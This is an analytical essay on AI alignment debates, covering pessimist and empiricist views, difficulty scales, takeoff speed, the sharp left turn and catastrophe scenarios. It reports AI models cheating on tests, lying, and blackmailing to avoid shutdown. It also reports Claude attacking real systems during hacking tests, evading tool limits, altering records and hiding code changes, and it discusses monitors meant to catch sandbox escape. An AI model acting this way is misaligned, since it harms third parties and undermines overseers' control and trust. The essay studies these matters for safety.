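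Yudkowsky and Soares present the argument to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that alignment methods have to work once an AI could overpower humanity, but that all the testing happens before then. Among other comparisons, they use space probes, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch. Since many probes do reach their destinations, the comparison supports near-certain doom only with a further claim, which Yudkowsky and Soares also make, that engineers understand rockets far better than anyone understands what goes on inside an AI.

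### Many failures first

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) replies to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, that no existing plan is likely to work without a lot of revision, and that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accuses Yudkowsky of wrongly inferring from this last point that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can already fail safely at many things, because they have toy versions of alignment failures to study and standards for understanding models that they can't yet meet.

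Christiano thinks deception is one of the problems researchers can study in advance. If they fail to solve it, we die regardless of the later problems. If they solve it, AI systems no longer hide the later problems, and researchers can work on them. The chance of survival is therefore the chance of solving deception multiplied by the chance of solving the rest given honest systems. The fact that deceptive systems would have hidden the rest doesn't lower either number.

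This is a good answer to the worry that AI will conceal problems, but it doesn't help with problems that don't exist yet in weaker systems. For those, Christiano relies on the claim that developers will keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases, with no sudden transfer from a low level to a high one. He also expects AI to help with alignment research in small ways before it can double the speed of AI research, and to help a great deal by the time it can. Humans would still have to judge the AI's proposals. Yudkowsky doubts that they could, while Christiano thinks checking is much easier than inventing in nearly every field.

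Christiano is less optimistic about institutions than about science. He thinks companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late. They may also ignore failures they could learn from.

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) updates the empiricists' case. Leike leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In early 2025, he wrote an internal memo because he was nervous about models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for results. Some of these models cheated on programming tests, others lied a lot, and most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He says the memo has not held up.

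He changed his mind mainly because of a kind of automated audit. One AI puts the model under study in a difficult situation, such as running a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get it to misbehave. A separate AI judges the results. Anthropic's models improved markedly on this measure between May and November 2025, and Leike says OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as the best of them. Simple remedies also worked against "agentic misalignment", where a model acts against the people it works for. After his team added some training examples and exercises aimed at the problem, it fell to almost zero in the team's tests.

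A model might do well in an audit only because it recognises that it is being audited. Leike's team found that one set of training data was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect it was being tested, and removed that data. The resulting model was less suspicious and also behaved better, whereas it should have behaved worse if the good behaviour were mostly an act. But this is one company's study of its own models, and Leike calls the audits very imperfect.

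Leike also says all this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once models do things people can't follow, improving them will be like raising a score on a test you can't look at and don't fully trust. He calls this the hard problem and says it remains unsolved.

Leike wants to first build an AI that is about as good as his team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than it trusts itself, then have that AI work out how to align superintelligence. People could check its work, since it would be at a human level in their own field. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading. The team had made little progress on "fuzzy" tasks, whose answers are hard to score, but Leike thinks researchers can get around much of this by choosing problems with measurable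 results and repeating the most interesting experiments many times.

One reader objected that science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. An AI researcher also makes dozens of small judgements in every project, such as what to plot or which pattern looks odd, so nobody can separate those judgements from the rest of the work and check them. This objection is troubling because even an honest assistant could persuade everybody that a method works if it were consistently wrong.

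*AGI Ruin* objects to modest plans on the grounds that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop other people from building a dangerous one. Leike's automated researcher doesn't have to stop anyone, but it has to finish its work in time. He accepts that automating research could speed up capabilities and leave little time for alignment.

### The premise on which they part

Yudkowsky, a pessimist, and Christiano, an empiricist, both accept that there will be many attempts at alignment before a single critical one. Yudkowsky writes that we can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. The two disagree about whether the last systems that are safe to get wrong will resemble the first dangerous one closely enough for the lessons to apply to it.

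This premise seems to be a crux between them. If Yudkowsky decided that the resemblance was close, step 4 of his argument would fail, and the critical try would be more like an experienced surgeon's next operation. He might still be fairly pessimistic, because he also thinks there is too little time. If Christiano decided that the resemblance was poor, he would lose much of his reason to trust experiments. The sharp left turn is the extreme case of a poor resemblance, but lessons could also fail to transfer without any sudden change.

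Some empiricists reject an earlier step, the claim that there is a critical try at all. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), that current strategies will be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and still be fine, because no new model will have a decisive advantage over everyone else. His reasons are that new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress so far has been very smooth.

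Christiano's and Garriga-Alonso's positions are easy to confuse because both rest on gradual progress. If progress is gradual, the first system that could take over will be only a little more capable than the one before it, so lessons from the earlier system are more likely to apply. But gradual progress alone doesn't give us another try if those lessons don't apply. For that, the rest of the world, including other AI systems, must also be strong enough to contain the failure.

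Even if AI capability rises smoothly, people's ability to check an AI's work might run out over a few months. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that existing methods for overseeing AI have worked better than he expected, but that a lot will start to break once models are far beyond human ability. Amodei, who heads the company where Leike works, thinks problems become especially likely as AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because it then has many more possible actions, including hiding what it does. This is close to Yudkowsky's step 4. Many empiricists agree with the pessimists about where the danger lies, but disagree about how well developers can prepare for it.

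### Two scales of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, catastrophe from a safety failure is very unlikely, and existing methods are largely sufficient. These include training on human feedback and "constitutional AI", in which a model learns from an AI's feedback based on written principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than humans, so nobody should build one.

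Anthropic assigned no probabilities to the three scenarios. It warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, which makes them hard to rule out by experiment.

Chris Olah, one of the company's founders, later drew the possible difficulty of alignment as a spectrum from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine and the Apollo programme as landmarks in between. Sammy Martin expanded it into a finer scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Each level roughly marks the least demanding approach that would work. At level 1, models turn out safe by default. Human feedback is enough at level 2 and constitutional AI at level 3. At level 4, developers need scalable oversight, ways to supervise work that people can't judge unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. The next levels add tools for inspecting a model's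 internals. Further up, experiments on safe systems no longer teach researchers enough, and at level 10 nobody can align a superintelligence.

The table below shows roughly how the two scales line up. For each level, it lists the work that would make sense if that level were correct. The placements are inferences from people's published views.

| Anthropic's scenario | Martin's levels | Work worth doing | Who is roughly here |
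|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1 | Preventing misuse and helping society adjust, with little new alignment research | Few alignment researchers |
| Optimistic | 2–3 | Applying feedback methods carefully and fixing bad behaviour as it turns up | Belrose, Pope, Garriga-Alonso |
| Intermediate | 4–6 | Scalable oversight, inspecting models' internals, producing failures deliberately in order to study them | Leike, Greenblatt, Christiano (with wide uncertainty) |
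| Between intermediate and pessimistic | 7–9 | Basic theory, and gaining time to develop it | Yudkowsky, Soares |
| Pessimistic | 10 | Showing that alignment can't work, and preventing anyone from building superintelligence | Yampolskiy |

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible, so he doesn't belong in the bottom row, where people often put him. His hypothetical textbook from the future would be useless if alignment were impossible. He and someone at level 10 may want the same policies for the next few decades, so they will be together on a map based on policy but not on one based on difficulty.

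Evan Hubinger, who tests Anthropic's alignment methods by trying to break them, is hard to place at one level because his estimate differs between present and future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current language models pretty well aligned. If alignment only required training away easily detected bad behaviour, he would put it at the trivial or steam-engine end and expect success. But he thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. That puts him at about level 3 for present models and somewhere higher for future ones. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up to Martin's article, also ties difficulty to the high-impact tasks people want AI to do and to how developers build it.

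The intermediate rows also contain people who disagree about nearly everything else. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues use to illustrate the dominance doctrine, argued in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that the problem is solvable but research is not on track. People in the structural risk cluster could be in any row. Someone might put alignment at level 2 and still expect competition between well-behaved systems to cause a catastrophe.

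Few people are certain how hard alignment is, and the probabilities they give to different levels of difficulty affect what they should work on. Suppose better oversight would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, but only if alignment is of intermediate difficulty, and theoretical work would cut it by 5 points, but only if alignment is very hard. Two people who agree on these figures can still choose different careers. One who sees a 50% chance of intermediate difficulty and a 20% chance of great difficulty expects oversight to cut the risk by 5 points and theory by 1. Another who puts those chances at 15% and 80% expects cuts of 1.5 points from oversight and 4 from theory.

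Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that it is a mistake to pick a convenient level of difficulty and plan for that one, since even if alignment is easy, you will probably guess wrong about how it is easy. But he also thinks that much of our chance of survival comes from the easier possibilities. His own research assumes that almost everything goes badly, though he doesn't mean this as a forecast.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

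Some people have become much more optimistic. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, Transformer reported. He found current models more aligned than he had expected. Later that year, Claude models repeatedly took unauthorised actions on real computer systems.

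Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The mistake was only partly innocent, because when Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. It never tried to hide its actions or coordinate with other agents, and never strayed from the exercise it was given.

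The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit Claude's hacking were off.

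Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, not all of which were hacking exercises. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and that these actions were much less serious than the earlier hacking incidents.

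These numbers can't be turned into a general rate of misbehaviour. Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but all 43 came from one hacking task with the safeguards off. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as its four, but in most of those transcripts Claude probably had no chance to do anything comparable.

Leike's article and *AGI Ruin* both predate the incidents, but both arguments can be applied to them. For empiricists, the incidents are useful failures, because nobody died and Anthropic found out and changed its procedures. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new classifier that watches for a model probing or escaping its test environment, blocks the action before it happens and alerts a person. After the October cases, the company also restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. Developers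 now know about a weakness they can try to train away in the next model.

Pessimists can reply that the classifier restrains the model without changing what it is inclined to do, and that a smart enough system could get around such restraints. They can also point out that detecting one incident took seven months, which may be too long with a dangerous system. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some that had internet access, including one with an incident from January that the company found only in August. In the larger search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Leike's reader worried about this sort of arrangement, in which a model checks for mistakes that it might be inclined to make or overlook.

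The incidents do little to settle the argument, because both camps expected something like them. If empiricists gave a 90% chance that models of this strength would cause minor trouble, and pessimists gave 95%, the incidents multiply the odds in favour of the pessimists by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The incidents are stronger evidence against the view that alignment is at level 1, since a model that is safe by default shouldn't knowingly attack real systems to finish an exercise. The absence of concealment is mildly encouraging, but pessimists expect concealment to become common only in more capable systems.

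Average behaviour is a poor guide here too. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) argues that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to offset the higher stakes. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as large. Empiricists and pessimists could agree on every audit score and still disagree about whether AI is getting safer.

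A better test is whether remedies developed on one model keep working on much stronger models and in situations that training didn't cover. By the summer of 2026, the evidence was mixed. Claude had improved greatly on the original blackmail tests, but researchers reported on Anthropic's alignment blog that models misbehaved in other simulated settings. The models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf.

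## Sudden or gradual: the sharp left turn and its critics

An alignment method that works on today's models may not work on much stronger ones. That depends partly on how fast capabilities grow and partly on whether alignment persists as they grow. These are separate questions. A model could become vastly more capable within a week and keep the goals its developers trained into it, or it could take ten years to make the same gains and gradually drift from those goals.

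Maps often merge the question of whether capabilities will jump with the question of whether alignment will fail, probably because the best-known positions answer both at once. People who expect a sharp left turn predict that capabilities will jump and alignment will fail, while people who hold the continuity view think capabilities and their problems will grow gradually enough for us to learn about stronger systems from failures in weaker ones. A map that places people on a single line between these two positions has no place for someone who expects a sudden jump and a good outcome.

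"Sudden" is ambiguous too. It can mean that AI progress breaks from its earlier trend, or only that the whole process is fast. Progress can follow a smooth trend and still go from human level to far beyond it in a few months. The table below uses the first meaning.

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), expects a jump in capabilities after which alignment no longer holds. Yudkowsky, his colleague at MIRI, agrees, and so does Byrnes, for different reasons. Garriga-Alonso thinks progress is smooth and that current alignment strategies will be enough. Christiano has also long expected continuous progress, but he is much less confident about alignment. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Christiano says he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control a superintelligence.

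No prominent researcher seems to confidently predict a sudden jump in capabilities and also expect alignment to survive it. Quintin Pope comes closest. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), he says a fast takeoff is possible and expects alignment techniques to mostly carry over if it happens.

| | Alignment mostly carries over | Alignment mostly fails to carry over |
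|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities break from the trend** | No firm holder; Pope is nearest | Soares, Yudkowsky, Byrnes |
| **Capabilities follow a trend, however steep** | Garriga-Alonso | Christiano, for any single present method and with wide uncertainty |

### The 2021 debate about takeoff

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in writing. Christiano argued, largely on economic grounds, that if a technology could make somebody enormously rich, people will build bad versions of it before they can build a good one. The first extremely powerful AI should therefore follow a slightly less powerful one that is already in wide use. He had earlier proposed counting takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy usually grows by about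 3%.

Yudkowsky thought AI might have little effect on the economy until shortly before it became dangerous. The usual argument for such a sudden change, which Soares also relies on, is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection worked on animals continuously, but once it had produced humans, records for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity rose sharply.

Christiano's side would have expected heavy investment in AI and widespread commercial use by now, but not AI that could take over. Yudkowsky's side would have expected less investment and less commercial use. Christiano was closer to the truth. One commenter on a later essay by Byrnes thought the heavy investment should shift the odds by about two to one towards a gradual takeoff. This modest shift would take someone who was 90% sure of a sudden takeoff down to 82%, and someone who was at 50% down to 33%.

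Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find near-term predictions they disagreed on, but they found one. Christiano put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI reached that standard in 2025. This shifts the odds by at least two to one back toward Yudkowsky, so the two points together leave the debate roughly where it started. Neither is much evidence about the stage of AI progress they were arguing over, which begins around the level of the best human researchers.

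Christiano's forecast has become much more alarming since then. In the November 2026 interview, he told Patel there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. If that happened and the world economy doubled in the following year, it would be a fast takeoff by his old test, because no four-year doubling would have come first.

Christiano hasn't obviously adopted Yudkowsky's picture, though. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano still describes a process in which AI gradually takes over more of the research that improves it, but he thinks we may be near the steep part and sees "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth. So you can no longer infer how many years someone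 thinks we have from the fact that they are a gradualist.

### When AI does the research

The main dispute about speed is now over what happens when AI systems do most AI research. Better AI speeds up the research, which produces still better AI. Whether this loop accelerates or dies out depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

Suppose a company has a fixed number of computers, and it takes six months to double the efficiency of its AI, which doubles the number of AI researchers it can run. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the growing workforce finishes the second in 6 × 1.5 / 2 = 4.5 months and the third in about 3.4. If this went on forever, all the doublings would fit into 24 months, so in practice progress would become extremely fast until it hit some other limit. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second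 takes 9 months and the third 13.5, so progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

Patel recently changed his mind about this. In an interview with Greenblatt, he had argued the sceptical side on whether AI research produces enough checkable results for AI to learn to do it. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thought that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could come as early as 2027.

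Some of his evidence comes from inside the companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic says Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents over the summer from about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000.

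The OpenAI figure measures how much people used AI, not how much it helped. METR's finding is more informative, but one doubling can't show whether the next will be faster or slower, which is what matters for the loop. The finding still persuaded several forecasters to move their dates earlier, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also devotes a section to the many who remained sceptical.

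Patel's other main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that although AI is starting to automate proof, there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to them, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know which recipe trains a better model. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier because many of the ideas already existed.

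This is a fair reply to Ord, but it leaves out that persistence helps less when each attempt takes a lot of time and computing power. A computer can check a proof quickly, while testing whether a training recipe works at full scale may take weeks on a great many chips.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that software improvements alone can keep the loop going. In a discussion with Kokotajlo on 27 November, he gave a 10–20% chance, over the next three years, of a loop that produces something like ten years of progress in six months. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises Erdil's view as about a 20% chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, earlier than the dates of 2045 and beyond that he gave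 in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast he recorded with Tamay Besiroglu in April 2025.

That podcast compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's related idea that developers of products such as self-driving cars have to test them in real conditions and wait for them to fail, and that people may not want to be the guinea pigs. Patel (2026) accepts part of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. When a reader objected that his daily work with AI looked nothing like the essay, Patel agreed that models' limited ability to learn holds back their productivity. AI research could therefore accelerate sharply inside a few companies while most offices change slowly.

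Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% isn't huge, and that society needs a workable plan in either case. The need for a plan therefore doesn't depend on which of them is right about takeoff speed. We may soon learn whose forecast is closer. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any game on Steam and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed.

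### Soares's argument

These forecasts leave open whether alignment would survive. Soares argues that it wouldn't, and his argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He points out that humans far surpassed chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

He expects that one team's AI will eventually start to do well far outside its training conditions. It will master subjects like physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. At the same moment, its alignment will turn out to have been shallow.

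Training can make an AI broadly capable without giving it the goals its developers have in mind. Many different tasks reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking, since those habits work everywhere, much as arithmetic works for both apples and money. An AI that has some of these habits tends to acquire the rest, which Soares compares to sliding into a well. But good thinking can serve almost any goal, so nothing comparable pulls an AI towards its developers' goals. The problem gets worse once the AI thinks well, because being shut down would interfere with nearly anything it might want. Its new abilities then work against whatever training made it accept shutdown.

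His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more surviving descendants, but the apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, without thinking about descendants. When humans became clever enough to understand what selection had favoured, they still didn't adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

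Soares also imagines a company called OpenMind, whose alignment work seems to be going well. Its AI follows instructions in plain English, lets designated characters remove it from games, avoids strip-mining in Minecraft, and answers moral questions as well as it answers others. After the sharp left turn, the AI still doesn't dismiss bad news as unlikely, because that trained habit helps with any goal. But its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it starts deceiving people when that is useful.

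On this account, good results before the turn offer no reassurance, so the hypothesis looks impossible to refute. Soares anticipated this objection. He said that good answers to moral questions wouldn't change his mind, but that two things might: a technical understanding of how intelligence works, or AI passing certain levels of capability without a turn. He couldn't define those levels but hoped to recognise them. He also admitted that, inconveniently, people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. Four years of better-behaved models therefore do little to refute his view, but the absence of a turn so far doesn't support it either.

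One commenter challenged the step from thinking well to resisting shutdown. The commenter asked why an AI would learn to do good science and to pursue goals consistently at about the same time, even if each has a common underlying structure and the two structures are fundamentally the same. Matter and energy are also the same thing at a deep level, but people who learned to harness enormous amounts of energy didn't become able to create enormous amounts of matter. An AI might likewise become superb at science long before it pursues goals consistently enough to resist being switched off. Soares's article doesn't establish how close together the two would come.

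### Three claims

Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, broke the hypothesis down into claims that a person can accept or reject separately:

1. An AI's capabilities generalise to many domains without specific training in them. Optional additions are that they do so in all domains at the same time, and that they do so in a sudden jump.
2. Alignment techniques that used to work fail during this transition.
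3. Humans can't step in to prevent the transition or to align the AI as it happens, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't find a solution in time.

The turn therefore doesn't have to be sudden to be dangerous. One that took three years could be just as deadly if the old techniques failed and nobody found new ones. Among the critics, Pope mainly rejects the second claim and the sudden form of the first, while Garriga-Alonso's belief that no new model will have a decisive advantage counts against the third.

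Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a jump could happen if the lack of one skill were holding back many of an AI's other skills. Suppose a model is good at planning, persuasion and programming but doesn't understand that it is an AI in training. Once it realises this, it can take its own situation into account when planning, and all its existing skills become more useful at once. Access to a lasting memory might have a similar effect, because knowledge could build up with little visible change until it reaches a critical point.

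One author later added that the more widely accepted account of AI takeover depends on only some of these claims. Capabilities have to generalise far and humans have to fail to step in, but the jump is unnecessary, and a weaker version of the second claim is enough. Refuting the sharp left turn therefore does not show that AI is safe.

### Is evolution any guide?

Pope argues that humans took off because culture let them pass on some of what they learned, and that this cause doesn't apply to AI. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Before culture, nearly all of that learning vanished when the animal died. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000, it would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

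Pope argues that AI developers don't throw away most of what is learned, as humans did each generation before culture preserved it. Developers already put most of their computing power into training one big model, so no sudden gain on the scale of the human one is available to them. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but that is no reason to expect other companies' cars to explode.

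He also denies that condoms are an example of alignment failing to carry over to a new environment. A modern person learned from scratch in the modern world, rather than being trained in an ancient environment and then moved, so comparing her with her ancestors is like comparing two separate training runs.

Pope argues that alignment techniques are largely compatible with advances in capabilities. He lists eight techniques, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances, such as better ways of choosing a model's size. In none of the 88 pairs does he expect the advance to make the technique fail catastrophically, and he expects ordinary engineering to fix most of the problems that arise. His main exception is research on models' internals, which may need new tools for a new kind of network.

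This is useful evidence about the kind of progress AI has made so far. But all eleven advances were improvements that people made to training or network design, and none let a model keep learning by itself for months. Pope is more worried about AI that keeps refining its own training data, because the feedback could carry it away from human values. He thinks the risk is manageable and suggests that researchers pick an alignment technique and a capability advance at random and test whether one interferes with the other.

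Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for training AI, but doesn't think this settles the matter. In his view, Pope explains how humans pass ideas on but neglects how they judge ideas and build on the good ones. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data and nobody marking their work. Our brains have barely changed in 100,000 years, and we have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons in that time. Language models, by contrast, have improved because people gave them more data, bigger networks and better training. For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the point at which AI can improve as humans did, without anyone's help.

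He replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and gives them drives that work well in Africa at the time. She returns today and finds ice cream, video games and birth control. The drives are the same, but humans have changed their own circumstances so much that their behaviour surprises her. An AI that invents technologies and ideas would change its circumstances too, and its behaviour might surprise its developers just as much.

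One reader replied that we give AI a far more detailed guide than hunger and pain, since it learns from millions of anecdotes, court cases and works of philosophy. Like Christiano, the reader thought that techniques should usually keep working if progress came in small steps, with each model perhaps 10% more capable than the last.

The small steps in the reader's second point add up. It takes about 24 steps of 10% to make a system ten times as capable. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step and nobody repairs anything between steps, it has only about a 62% chance of surviving them all. The continuity view therefore depends on people noticing failures and fixing them between steps. Byrnes answered that he was talking about a different kind of progress. He doesn't expect the change to happen overnight either. He guesses that it will take longer than a single training run, perhaps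 a couple of years, and that people will waste the time.

The neuroscientist and AI researcher Beren Millidge disagrees with Soares and argues that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. You can oppose a super-plague without knowing how to make one, and an AI that learned your preferences could apply them to plans far beyond your abilities.

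Byrnes thinks much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about supervision. If people check each step, they can tell the AI what they think of every new option. If the AI works alone for a long time, it may come to think in terms that its training never covered, and nobody will be there to say how the old preferences apply. Companies have strong reasons to let AI work alone for longer, so Millidge's argument may be right about how people use AI now but less reliable later.

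### A jump from a different kind of AI

Byrnes argues for a sudden takeoff in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will instead discover a learning algorithm more like the human brain's. He argues that the brain's algorithm must be fairly simple because its design fits into our small genome.

Byrnes guesses that training such an AI to human level from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card. Once the approach began to do anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence might take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. The *AI 2027* scenario, which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes's version would produce a very sharp takeoff even if the AI never improved its own code. He estimated that human-level AI of this kind was probably 5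 to 25 years away.

An obvious reply, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that somebody would already have found an algorithm this valuable. Byrnes answered that simple ideas can be very hard to find, and noted that the Riemann hypothesis remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. The problem that Patel cites, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, carries the same prize, and AI solved it in 2026. This casts doubt on another of Byrnes's predictions, that language models would be no more than a helpful tool in finding the new approach, like earlier software. If they can solve a problem that hard, they may also do much of the search for the new algorithm, and the jump would then grow out of the gradual process that most researchers already expect.

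One critic gave only about a 3% chance that a small team with very little computing power would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, ahead of any better-equipped group. The critic gave about a 10% chance to a smaller jump, worth at least two years of normal progress, happening before AI fully automates AI research. Developers could also combine a brain-like algorithm with what language models already know, which might make the change more gradual.

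Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. He therefore shares a cell of the table with Soares but has a different crux. Stronger and better-behaved language models would do little to reassure him about an AI that works differently. But a language model that could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help would undermine his main premise.

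### How far alignment training carries now

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic measured how far alignment training carries over in existing models. In one experiment on older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how the model itself behaved in fictional dilemmas. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero, even though giving good advice is quite different from behaving well.

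Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, it did better on the test but not in separate audits.

These results partly support each side. Training on advice carried over to a new kind of situation, as Millidge would expect. Training on the test cases produced a good score and little else, which is a small-scale version of OpenMind's mistake. But in this case, at least, the audits detected that the good score was falsely reassuring.

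In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, was more pessimistic about alignment training in general. He wrote that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, since a few methods can work well while most don't. It supports Soares's suspicion that alignment is shallow, but it also means that shallow alignment is already visible in models too weak to take over, which gives researchers the kind of early failure that the continuity view relies on.

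Both sources are about how a model behaves in new situations while its abilities stay roughly the same. Soares's prediction is about a model whose abilities jump, so neither source shows what would happen in that case. A closer test would be to align a model, train it intensively on new skills or let it learn by itself for a long time, and then measure how much of the alignment was left. If the alignment disappeared, that would be strong evidence for Soares's second step. If it survived, Pope's view would look more plausible, but Soares could still say that the model hadn't reached the level of ability where he expects the turn.

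## Which catastrophe to expect: takeover, gradual loss of control or human misuse

How much alignment would help depends partly on which catastrophe you expect. An AI that stayed aligned however capable it became could still help cause one. Its owner might order it to overthrow the government, or companies might hand so many decisions to obedient AI systems that nobody could stop people from losing their place in the economy.

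In August 2020, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

- Superintelligence: a single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what we value.
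- Influence-seeking: developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence. Once the AIs are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- Easily measured goals: AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
- War: people fight a war that AI has made worse, and their deliberate acts, such as using nuclear weapons, cause a catastrophe that wouldn't have happened without AI.
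- Misuse: somebody intentionally uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, other than in such a war.

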